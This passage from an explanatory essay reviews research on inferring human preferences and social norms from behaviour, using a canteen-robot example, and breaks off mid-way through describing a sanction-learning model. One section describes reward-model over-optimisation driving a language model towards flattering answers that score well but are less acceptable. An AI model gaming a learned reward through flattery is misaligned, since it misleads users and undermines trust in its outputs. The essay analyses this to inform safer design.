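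Wrong beliefs about the world cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate show this with a slippery grid, which works like a wet kitchen floor. Suppose a cook who steps to the right is equally likely to go straight right, right and forwards, or right and back. One cook gets 1 point for any of these. Another loses 1 point for going straight right but gets 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, so the two behave identically on the wet floor. If a robot watching them thinks the floor is dry and a step to the right always goes straight right, it can't tell whether a cook wants to go straight right or avoid it.

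### When a better model guarantees better preferences

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging answer to the same question.

The discouraging answer applies when actions vary continuously, such as where a cook puts down a cup. For any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and is likely to have produced those observations, but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. Suppose the robot has seen a cook put a cup down at one exact spot. The constructed cook follows the robot's model, except that if she has a certain unusual preference, she is a billion times more likely to use that spot. The spot can be so small that this exception hardly changes her overall behaviour, but it makes the unusual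 preference by far the best explanation for where she put the cup. A robot that doesn't know about the exception will infer a different preference.

Hong and colleagues regard this as an unlikely case, since someone has to place the quirk exactly where the data fall. Their encouraging answer needs two conditions. Under the true human model, a single set of reward parameters θ\* must fit the observations best. And for both the true and the assumed model, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the parameters change, everywhere by at least some amount c. This is *strong log-concavity*, and it means that a change in what people want always shows in what they do. The learner's estimate θ̃ then satisfies

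$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where π\* is how the person behaves, π̃ is how the learner's model says someone with those wants would behave, and the average on the right is over the situations the person gets into. The squared error in the inferred reward is thus at most proportional to the error in the human model. To halve the guaranteed error itself, designers have to make the model four times as accurate by this measure.

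The cook with the pans meets both conditions if the value of a clean kitchen lies between 0 and 3. The table gives the robot's error when it assumes 0.9 and has plenty of data, next to the largest error the bound allows.

| How much the morning really counts the night before | Value the robot infers (truth: 3) | Its error | Largest error under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
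| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 11.4 |

The guarantee is strong when the model is nearly correct, but for the very short-sighted cook it allows an error of 11 points on a 3-point scale, so it rules out no possible error.

Hong and colleagues also tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred preferences in practice. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal and a nearer stopping point, and either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, the learner had to infer where the pilot was trying to land. Many of the ten human players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the learner's human model from a near-perfect pilot into the imitation. The error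 in the inferred landing site fell steadily as the model improved, with no sudden jumps. But each test had only one unknown number to infer, which makes it hard for very different preferences to produce the same behaviour.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor or in beliefs about the world causes only a small error in the predicted behaviour and therefore, under their conditions, in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the same small errors rule out any useful guarantee. The two results differ mainly in which reward functions the learner has to consider.

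As Anna's rewards change gradually into Ben's, her behaviour stays the same. Each action's log-probability is therefore constant, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Strong log-concavity excludes such pairs, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function unless the designers restrict the list. They also count a single bad pair as a failure, even if the inference works for almost everyone. By contrast, Hong and colleagues consider only the person's actual preferences and average over the data she might produce.

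Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. Suppose a cook prefers the trolley by 0.01 points and the robot infers that she prefers carrying by hand by 0.01. Hong and colleagues would measure the distance between the parameters and get an error of 0.02, while Skalse and Abate would get the largest possible error because the order is reversed. The smaller figure is more sensible here, since the cook hardly cares which she uses. But a small distance between parameters can also hide a reversal that matters, if the robot later faces a long series of choices that depend on that small difference.

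Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit people's behaviour equally well, even under a correct model, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede that it does not hold in some simple navigation problems. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions could remove some of their counterexamples. For example, if people get reward from only one kind of step, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

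Limited capacity is an advantage here. A robot with one number for speed and one for noise, both of which affect what people do every day, is close to the case that Hong and colleagues describe. A robot that stores its reward function in a large neural network can represent Anna's preferences, Ben's and any in between. But neither theorem shows whether speed and noise cover what people care about.

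### Biased people can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and measured how well a learner could infer what they wanted. Some were short-sighted, and others overestimated their control over events, expected good luck, or cared only about the best moment of an experience. The researchers used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

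When the learner knew the bias, most kinds of biased behaviour were more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, at least for some strengths of the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. A driving simulation shows how biased behaviour can be more informative. A car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions, so a learner needed 2 bits to identify it. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner got almost no information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which gave the learner about 1 bit.

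The benefit disappeared when the learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational. The learner often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues scored each learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The score of the robot that watched the short-sighted cook for ten evenings rose from 0.69 to 4.75.

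In many cases, knowing what kind of bias a person had was enough for the learner to do much better than with the Boltzmann assumption, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong or confused one form of short-sightedness with another. The cook's case suggests that this has limits. If the robot accounts for her short-sightedness but assumes she counts the morning at 0.3, it infers that a clean kitchen is worth 2 points to her, which is much closer to the true 3 than the 0.67 it inferred by ignoring the bias. If it overcorrects and assumes 0.1, it infers 6 points, which is further from 3 than 0.67 is.

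Chan and colleagues simulated people who each had one bias, which the researchers knew exactly. Real people have several biases at once, so these results indicate how much a good model of people would help, but not how to build one.

### Options the person never had

A learner that correctly models how a person chooses can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

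Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes through four grid worlds containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot's model treated as available. They measured the robot's *regret*, here the reward it lost compared with a robot given the person's real options.

| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's list of her options | Average regret |
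|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missing some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | 0.00 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Includes extra options | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. In the last row, however, regret was occasionally very high, reaching 24.7. The route the person chose there could be the worst one on the robot's list. She had chosen it to avoid even worse routes, but the robot didn't know about those, so it concluded that she wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava. In the row above, the robot's list included every route she had turned down, which prevented this reversal. Freedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the list of options too long rather than too short.

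The extra options can still mislead, as the peanuts show, and in a community norms are often the reason. For example, the staff never clear the window table at noon because of a rule. A robot that counts clearing it among their options but doesn't know the rule may mistake the norm for a preference, and conclude that they dislike the table or enjoy seeing dirty plates on it. If it then tries to help by keeping the table dirty after two, it will be doing something none of the staff wants.

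### When a small error becomes a large loss

If the robot thinks a clean kitchen is worth 2.83 points instead of 3, the error will rarely change its decision. A small error becomes dangerous when an agent searches many options for the one with the highest score, because the search can pick an option only because its score is too high.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an agent that passes a test of how well its values match people's and then optimises the world with growing power. They call its values *catastrophic* if, as that power grows without bound, the optimisation always leads to the worst outcome by people's standards. In their simplest case, there are finitely many outcomes, scored from 0 to 1, and people regard none as perfect. If the test allows the agent to be wrong about even one outcome, catastrophic values can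 pass it.

Suppose the canteen has 200 possible ways of running an evening, and the robot scores 199 of them exactly as the staff do but gives the worst one full marks. If it picked at random, it would choose the bad evening once in 200 times, but if it always picks the highest score, it will choose that evening every time. Cross and colleagues suggest a safer design called a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. A robot that chose from its top 20 evenings would pick the bad one once in 20 times.

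Having outcomes that people consider perfect gives some protection against catastrophic values, because such values must be wrong about every perfect outcome as well as the worst one. This protection disappears when outcomes vary continuously. However strict the test, some values can pass it by agreeing with people's values almost everywhere, yet still rate the worst outcome and those very close to it far too highly.

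An agent can also care about all the right things but weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it gives the number of meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The robot that values a clean kitchen at 0.67 points has made this kind of error. Such an agent still takes every opportunity to improve one thing without making the others worse, so the worst possible result depends on how bad the most lopsided trade-offs are.

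These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues point out that their spike is an unnatural construction and that most values that pass a strict test would probably be fine. For the canteen, this means that average error is a poor measure of safety for a robot that optimises hard. Designers also need to know whether its errors lie among the outcomes it scores highest.

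The same problem arises with language models trained on human comparisons. In this method, people choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned score as a mixture of how acceptable an answer really is, q, and a feature that wins comparisons without making the answer better, s:

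$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose α is 0.9, so the score depends mostly on whether the answer is acceptable. A plain answer is acceptable 60 per cent of the time and lacks the extra feature, so it scores 0.54. A flattering answer is acceptable 50 per cent of the time and has the feature in full, so it scores 0.55. If the model starts by giving both answers equally often, mild optimisation with λ = 1 raises the odds of the flattering answer by only 1 per cent. With λ = 0.001, the flattering answer becomes 22,000 times as likely as the plain one, and the share of acceptable answers falls from 55 to 50 per cent.

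The extra feature can come from the raters' limits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes what people choose in a comparison from the evaluation they intend, which takes everything relevant into account. A wrong model of people treats a hurried choice as a considered one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the answers people are comparing. With a low β, a choice between a plain answer and a flattering one would count as weak evidence.

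### How a designer can notice

The clearest sign that a model of people is wrong is someone making a choice that the model rules out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot that sees such a choice should fall back on a safe default behaviour. The Boltzmann model never rules anything out, so its designers have to look for choices to which it assigns very low probability, or for frequencies that differ from its predictions.

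Such a check can come too late. The robot with two hypotheses expects that on 73 per cent of evenings the cook will leave her pans, but she does so on 60 per cent. It would take about 45 evenings for that gap to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for suspecting that a model is wrong. By then the robot would put the odds against the truth at nearly two billion to one. Designers should therefore check how well the leading hypothesis predicts, not only how far it leads the others.

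A perfect fit doesn't prove that the model is right either. Skalse and Abate note that if someone sometimes takes every available action, there is a reward function under which their behaviour is Boltzmann-rational. The robot that could choose any value for a clean kitchen settled on 0.67 and predicted the cook's evenings exactly. To detect the error, it has to observe her in a situation where short-sightedness makes no difference. Suppose she sometimes finds dirty pans when she arrives in the morning, and can give up 1 point of rest to have a clean kitchen at once. The robot predicts that she will scrub them 42 per cent of the time, but she does so 88 per cent of the time. If the same preference seems to be worth 0.67 points in the evening and 3 in the morning, the robot's model of her is probably wrong about how she weighs later rewards. This check takes little memory, since the robot only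 has to keep two estimates instead of one.

Estimates can also drift over the weeks because the cook's wants have changed or because she is still learning her job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect people mostly assumed that their way of behaving stays fixed. A robot that makes this assumption about a new cook will read her early mistakes as preferences. Circular choices are another warning sign. If she chooses the trolley over a tray and the tray over carrying by hand, but reliably chooses carrying by hand over the trolley, no single reward function can explain her choices, and the robot has probably missed something that differs between the three situations.

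Some of these problems affect only part of what the robot has learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which is low when people's behaviour is erratic with respect to that feature. If the cook is consistent about speed but erratic about noise, the robot can rely on what it has inferred about speed and ask her about noise.

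## Inferring rules from compliance, violations and sanctions

The robot has to include the window-table rule among its hypotheses, and estimate how people would behave with and without it, to avoid mistaking the rule for a dislike of the table. It can then learn from people who leave the table alone, people who clear it anyway, and the frowns that follow.

### What an avoidance is worth

Suppose the robot again gives the rule a prior of 10 per cent. Before two o'clock, it watches waiters walk past dirty plates on the window table. It assumes that they leave the plates there 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists, and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't, since they are often busy with something else. The sum is easier with odds. The prior is odds of 1 to 9, and each avoidance multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. After ten avoidances they are

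$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^{10}\approx 11,$$

which is a probability of 92 per cent.

The robot could instead clear the table itself and see whether anyone frowns. It now knows the staff better than it did on its first day, and it estimates the chance of a frown at 70 per cent if it breaks a rule and 2 per cent otherwise. One frown therefore multiplies the odds that clearing the table breaks a rule by 35, which raises the probability from 10 to 80 per cent. It would take nearly eight avoidances to provide as much evidence.

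A frown at a colleague is just as informative in itself, but the colleague's action is evidence against the rule. Under the robot's assumptions, a waiter clears the table 5 per cent of the time if the rule exists and 40 per cent if it doesn't, so seeing a waiter clear it divides the odds that the rule exists by 8. If someone then frowns at him, the two observations together raise the probability of the rule only from 10 to 33 per cent. If nobody frowns, the probability falls to 0.4 per cent.

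All these figures depend on the robot's guess that people would avoid the table 60 per cent of the time without a rule. Suppose there is no rule, but the staff avoid the window table 93 per cent of the time because it is far from the kitchen. After seeing ten avoidances, a robot that knows this raises its probability that a rule exists only from 10 to 12 per cent, while one that still assumes 60 per cent raises it to 92 per cent and wrongly infers a rule.

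Watching for longer makes this worse. Each time the staff clear the table, the robot loses as much confidence in the rule as it gained from about four and a half avoidances. But the staff avoid the table 93 per cent of the time, so avoidances are far more than four and a half times as common as clearings. After 30 sightings, two of them clearings, the robot would be more than 99.8 per cent sure of a rule that doesn't exist. With these assumptions, it ends up convinced whenever the staff leave the table uncleared more than 82 per cent of the time, whatever their reason. If the robot cleared the table four times itself and nobody frowned, that would undo the effect of the first ten avoidances, but a robot that believes in the rule has no incentive to try. A safer check is to look at another table equally far from the kitchen. If the staff neglect that one just as often, distance is probably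 the reason.

### Norms are shared, wants are personal

The number of different people who avoid the action also matters. If the 95 and 60 per cent describe waiters rather than occasions, each waiter either always leaves the table or always clears it. Ten avoidances by the same waiter then give no more evidence than one and raise the probability only to 15 per cent, while ten by ten different waiters still raise it to 92 per cent. This is because personal taste can explain one person's habit but is a poor explanation for ten people doing the same thing.

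Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason like this. They gave 200 US adults two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table although the restaurant has a tray return. An observer the diner hasn't noticed either asks the diner to return the tray or says nothing. In the other story, someone drops paper in the street. Participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone ignore it, but more likely again if the observer objected. The robot makes the same kind of inference when a colleague clears the window table.

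Some participants judged how likely people were to act or object, given what they wanted and whether a norm existed. Tan and Ong used these judgments to predict what other participants would infer. Predictions from a model with norms but no desires correlated with those inferences at only 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the litter story, compared with 0.83 to 0.98 for models with both. In the litter story, the best model had norms changing both what people want and, separately, what they do. In the tray story, a model in which norms affect what people do only by changing what they want fitted slightly better, although participants' own estimates contradicted it. A robot that predicts how people will interpret each other's conduct needs some estimate of what each person wants as well as of the rules, but the study doesn't settle how to combine them.

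### Learning from 68 candidate rules

So far the robot has had one rule in mind. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a learner that considers dozens at once. A *Markov game* is a model in which several agents act in the same environment, their joint actions determine the next state, and each agent has its own reward function. Oldenburg and Tan add norms to it and call the result a *norm-augmented Markov game*. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history h and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Each agent starts with a prior for each norm, meaning the probability that everyone complies with it nearly all the time. It also loses reward for breaking norms that it believes in:

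$$R'(h) = R(h) - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu \mid h)\,C(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

where R is the agent's ordinary reward and C(ν) is the cost of a violation. If the robot is 92 per cent sure of the window-table rule and a violation costs 1 point, clearing the table early loses it 0.92 points. The designers build this cost in, so the method explains how an agent learns what the norms are and takes for granted that it wants to follow them.

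Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids an action that would produce a specified result, such as moving onto a square that has apples on it and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, once more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

To judge how well a rule explains someone's behaviour, the learner works out what that person would plan to do if the rule were in force. It assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 and lowers the value of actions that break the rule. This calculation replaces the guess of 60 per cent. Suppose the window table is on a waiter's way, so clearing it is worth 0.4 points more to him than going on to the next table, and breaking a rule lowers an action's value by 1 point. He leaves the table 40 per cent of the time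 without the rule and 65 per cent with it. Ten avoidances then raise the robot's belief in the rule from 10 to 93 per cent. If the table is so far away that clearing it is worth 3 points less than the alternative, he leaves it 95 per cent of the time without the rule and 98 per cent with it, and ten avoidances raise the robot's belief only to 13 per cent. The robot therefore no longer infers a false rule about distant tables, provided it is right about how much people mind the walk.

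To keep the calculation manageable, the learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain and plans accordingly, so it doesn't have to estimate each person's beliefs about the rules. Oldenburg and Tan accept that this assumption is often false. In the canteen, if a new waiter clears the window table because nobody has told him about the rule, the learner counts this as heavily against the rule as if an experienced waiter had done it.

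The other simplification is that the learner stores one probability for each of the 68 candidate rules, rather than one for each of the 2^68 (about 3 × 10^20) combinations of rules that could be in force. It updates each rule's probability by Bayes' rule, as if that rule were the only one that might exist.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world where agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", followed up to five rules. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. It gave each of the 68 candidate rules a prior of 5 per cent and accepted a rule once its probability reached 95 per cent. With the figures used for the window table, reaching that threshold would take thirteen avoidances or two frowns. But no agent in this world sanctioned another,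 so the learner could infer rules only from how the others behaved.

The table gives averages over 13 runs. *Recall* is the share of rules in force that the learner accepted, and *precision* is the share of accepted rules that were in force.

| Rules in force | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
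| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With five rules in force, the learner found about four of them in 300 steps, whereas earlier methods without explicit rules needed millions of steps. However, its precision was 0.32, so it accepted roughly thirteen rules, about nine of which were wrong. By the same rough calculation, it accepted about eleven wrong rules when three were in force and nine when one was. Precision rose with the number of real rules mainly because the number of wrong ones stayed about the same.

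### Why the learner found too many rules and missed a real one

Some of the false rules came from accidental compliance. The learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move while more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it hardly ever got that dirty. The canteen robot could similarly conclude that nobody may clear tables by candlelight, when nobody has needed to because the lights have never failed. The distant table is a milder case of the same problem. People can't show that they respect a rule unless they have a chance to break it, so a learner should count those chances before it accepts a prohibition.

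Other false rules overlapped with true ones. A cleaner who cleans the river whenever it is more than 30 per cent dirty also complies with a rule to clean it at 35 per cent, at 40, and so on. The list of candidates had seven such thresholds for the cleaner alone. If the learner had considered the rules together, one rule could have explained the behaviour and left the others with little support. Because it updated each rule separately, it counted the same observations as evidence for all of them.

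The same problem can arise in the canteen. Suppose the robot gives two rules, "leave the window table until two" and "leave the window table all day", a prior of 10 per cent each, then sees ten avoidances before two. If it treats the rules as alternatives, it ends up with 48 per cent for each and 4 per cent for no rule. It is almost sure that there is a rule but not when it ends, so it has good reason to watch what happens after two. If it updates the rules separately, each reaches 92 per cent, and two more avoidances take both past the 95 per cent threshold. The robot then follows both rules and leaves the plates on the window table all afternoon.

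Overlap can also be harmless. A robot that already cleans at 30 per cent would act the same if it also believed that it must clean at 40, so some of the nine false rules would never have changed what the learner did. Precision counts these rules the same as a ban on moving when the river is dirty, which could stop an agent from doing its work. The measure therefore exaggerates the damage, though the averages don't show by how much.

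The learner mostly missed one rule, which required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. This obligation was hard to fulfil because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. Even after 300 steps, the learner's confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4, and the learner often inferred that the rule did not exist. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner would distinguish between failing to comply and having nothing to comply with. Effort is a useful clue, because a farmer who chases the cleaner with apples but never catches up is still behaving like someone who owes a payment.

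Oldenburg and Tan also used these agents to study how norms pass between generations and how new ones arise. They say their learner runs more slowly than methods without explicit rules because it has to plan other people's actions under each candidate rule. The 68 probabilities take almost no memory, so the obstacle for a small robot is computation.

### Learning from sanctions alone, or from plans alone

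Earlier methods each relied on one kind of evidence. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, starts from sanctions. The learner records events, collects the sequences that came before a sanction, and treats actions that recur across them as candidate prohibitions. In the canteen, the robot might note the last five things each person did before someone frowned. If "cleared the window table" is on every list and "picked up a fork" is on half of them, clearing the table is the better candidate.

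Obligations are harder to infer from sanctions, because the sanction is for something the person didn't do. A diner might be scolded after eating, standing up and leaving, none of which is unusual. To find the missing act, the robot has to compare the sequences that ended in a scolding with those that didn't, and notice that the diners who weren't scolded returned their trays before they left.

A method based on sanctions cannot infer rules from a community where everybody follows them. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), which Oren and Meneguzzi first presented in 2013, uses compliance as evidence instead. The observer works out where each agent is going and which routes it could take. It then looks for places that agents always avoid or always visit, and treats these as prohibited or obligatory. The simplest form of the method assumes that nobody breaks a rule. According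 to Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, a version that tolerates violations needs too much memory for any environment of a reasonable size.

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines the two sources. For each candidate rule, the learner tracks the odds that the rule exists against the hypothesis that there are no rules at all. It updates these odds from the route an agent takes and any sanction along the way. Suppose a waiter has four equally good routes to the kitchen, and a candidate rule forbids one of them. In most of their tests, Cranefield and colleagues assumed that agents take the rule into account 99 per cent of the time. Seeing the waiter take a permitted route then multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and seeing him take the forbidden one divides them by 100.

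Sanctions are very strong evidence in this model. Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99 per cent of violations and sanction 99 per cent of those they notice, while sanctions for other reasons follow 1 per cent of steps. A sanction after a suspected violation therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 98, and the absence of one divides them by 50. Real communities are much less consistent. With the robot's figures for the canteen, a sanction multiplies the odds by 35, and the absence of one divides them by about 3.

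They tested the learner on a network of 35 places. The learner followed the rules it ranked highest, and they measured precision, the share of its journeys that broke no real rule, and recall, the share of permitted journeys that it still regarded as permitted. These measures avoid penalising the learner for overlapping rules that make no difference to behaviour. The table gives percentages after 20 observations, with precision first.

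| Chance that agents ignore the rules | Bayesian learner | Mining sanctions | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods inferred so many restrictions that they left the agent with almost no permitted journeys. The comparison probably favours the new method, because the hidden rules were written in the rule language it uses, a possible mismatch that Cranefield and colleagues mention. The Bayesian learner also knew where each agent was going and which routes were available, which a newcomer may not, and sanctions always followed violations immediately. Even so, about a third or more of the journeys it planned after 20 observations broke a real rule in three of the four conditions, and its best precision was 67 per cent.

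A learner can't tell some rules apart, however much behaviour it observes. If there are only two routes to the kitchen, a rule forbidding one produces the same behaviour as a rule requiring the other. Confusing the two rules does no harm until a third route opens, which only the first rule would allow.

Newer work also combines the two kinds of evidence. In the NormGym tests, Li and colleagues expect that compliance will narrow the list of possible norms and that sanctions will show directly which acts the community forbids. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still treats how a learner can detect prohibitions that nobody enforces as a separate question.

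### Intervals for rules that people disagree about

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The robot's 10 per cent for the window-table rule could be a guess on its first day or the result of a month of observation. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give each norm an interval instead. The lower end is the weight of evidence that supports the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. With no evidence the interval runs from 0 to 1, and it narrows as evidence comes in. The learner doesn't need a prior, which helps a newcomer that has no good basis for choosing one.

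Their norms are also specific to places. They had asked people which of 14 actions were permissible in scenes such as a library and a boardroom. The learner processed the answers one at a time, combining each with its current interval. In one simulation, two learners processed the same answers while moving from the library to the boardroom. One always had certain information about which room it was in, while the other had uncertain information around the doorway and counted evidence from there partly towards both rooms.

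| Is it permissible? | People who said yes | Interval of the learner that knew the room | Interval of the learner that was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |

The unsure learner had narrower intervals because it used the answers from the doorway twice, but all three intervals miss the true figure. Everyone approved of talking in the boardroom, and the learner counted some of that approval in its estimate for the library. These are single runs, though the mechanism is general. Narrow intervals show that a learner has plenty of evidence, but it may have assigned that evidence to the wrong situation. A canteen robot whose clock runs ten minutes slow would see people clear the window table when it read 1:55, and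 would become steadily more certain that the rule was weak.

Computing the intervals also takes a lot of work, even though each norm has only two numbers, because the algorithm starts from every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For 14 actions, there are 16,384 patterns. The algorithm would be impractical for the canteen's 200 combinations of table and time.

### Constraints inferred from good behaviour

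Roboticists call a similar problem *inverse constraint learning*. They usually assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and ask what limits would explain why the demonstrator didn't achieve more. In one common approach, the robot first plans the best possible lunch service with no restrictions, and so clears the window table at noon. It then marks as forbidden anything in its plan that the staff never do. It plans again within these limits, and repeats the process until its plans look like the staff's behaviour.

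The limits it learns this way may not be the ones people have in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, the method finds every state from which a breach is unavoidable, not only the breach itself. Suppose staff must not hit a glass door with a trolley, and a loaded trolley at full speed takes two metres to stop. Careful staff won't push one towards the door at full speed from less than two metres away. They would behave the same whether they were avoiding the door or this wider zone, so no number of safe journeys can show which rule they are following.

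This matters when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. A light robot that can stop in 20 centimetres will needlessly stay two metres away, while a heavy one that needs four metres to stop can respect the two-metre limit and still go through the glass. A sanction could resolve the ambiguity if it came only when a trolley touched the door. Sanctions would also help with another weakness. The method treats everything people consistently avoid in the same way, so it could learn to avoid a hot stove and the window table without learning that only one of these habits reflects a norm.

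Until recently, researchers had to choose between two kinds of methods for learning constraints. Some use optimal control and need little data, but they usually require an exact description of the world and of the form the constraint takes. Others use reinforcement learning and are more flexible, but they often have to explore, which can mean breaking the rules they are supposed to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two. Its learner sees only good behaviour, from which it builds a local model of the world. It then generates small variations on the expert's actions that would have earned more reward, and treats them as probable violations, since an expert would have chosen them if they were allowed. In simulated robot control, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods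 that avoid exploration.

A canteen robot could use the same idea. It sees a waiter with an empty tray pass the window table, which he could have cleared in a few seconds. If it knows that he wants to clear as many tables as possible, it can infer that something stopped him, perhaps a rule. But if he was on his way to his break, the robot will suspect a rule that doesn't exist. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake by assuming that the learner knows the reward.

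Their method relies on a condition from optimisation that also explains what compliance can and can't teach. Write a rule as c ≤ 0, where c measures how far someone has gone over the limit. For a person who is doing as well as possible within the rule, there is a number λ, the reward they would gain from a slight relaxation of it, and

$$\lambda \, c = 0.$$

So λ can be above zero only when the person is at the limit. A rule that nobody is tempted to break has a λ of zero everywhere, and people would behave the same way without it. If the staff never wanted to clear the window table before two, the robot couldn't discover the rule by watching them, and would have to break it or see someone else break it.

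A learner can deliberately create situations that tempt people to break a possible rule. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner chooses where each demonstration starts and ends so that the expert's route reduces its uncertainty about the constraint. The canteen robot might clear all but one of the tables by one o'clock and watch whether an idle waiter clears the last one. Suppose he would clear it 95 per cent of the time if there were no rule against it and 5 per cent of the time if there were. If he left it alone, the robot's probability that the rule exists would rise from 10 to 68 per cent, a larger increase than six ordinary avoidances would produce.

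## Learning rules by trial and error from public sanctions

A robot can learn to leave the window table alone without considering any candidate rules. It needs a neural network that turns camera images into actions, and a learning method that makes an action less likely when bad results follow. After enough frowns, the robot leaves the table alone when it sees it at midday. The rule then exists only as a pattern in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

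Researchers call this *model-free* learning because the agent has no model of how the world or other people work. In its plain form, the agent treats being frowned at as a loss of reward, so it learns nothing from frowns at other people. Leibo and colleagues also point out this limitation.

### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, added a component that learns from everybody's sanctions. Their agents live in simulated worlds and sanction each other with a short-range beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The design, called the Classifier Norm Model, works like this:

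1. All sanctions are public. Whenever one agent has another in range, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of what the deciding agent saw and what it did.
2. Each agent trains its own *classifier*, a network that looks at the picture from just before the decision and predicts the probability *q* of a zap. The training penalty is −log *q* if a zap followed and −log(1 − *q*) if not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.1 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong.
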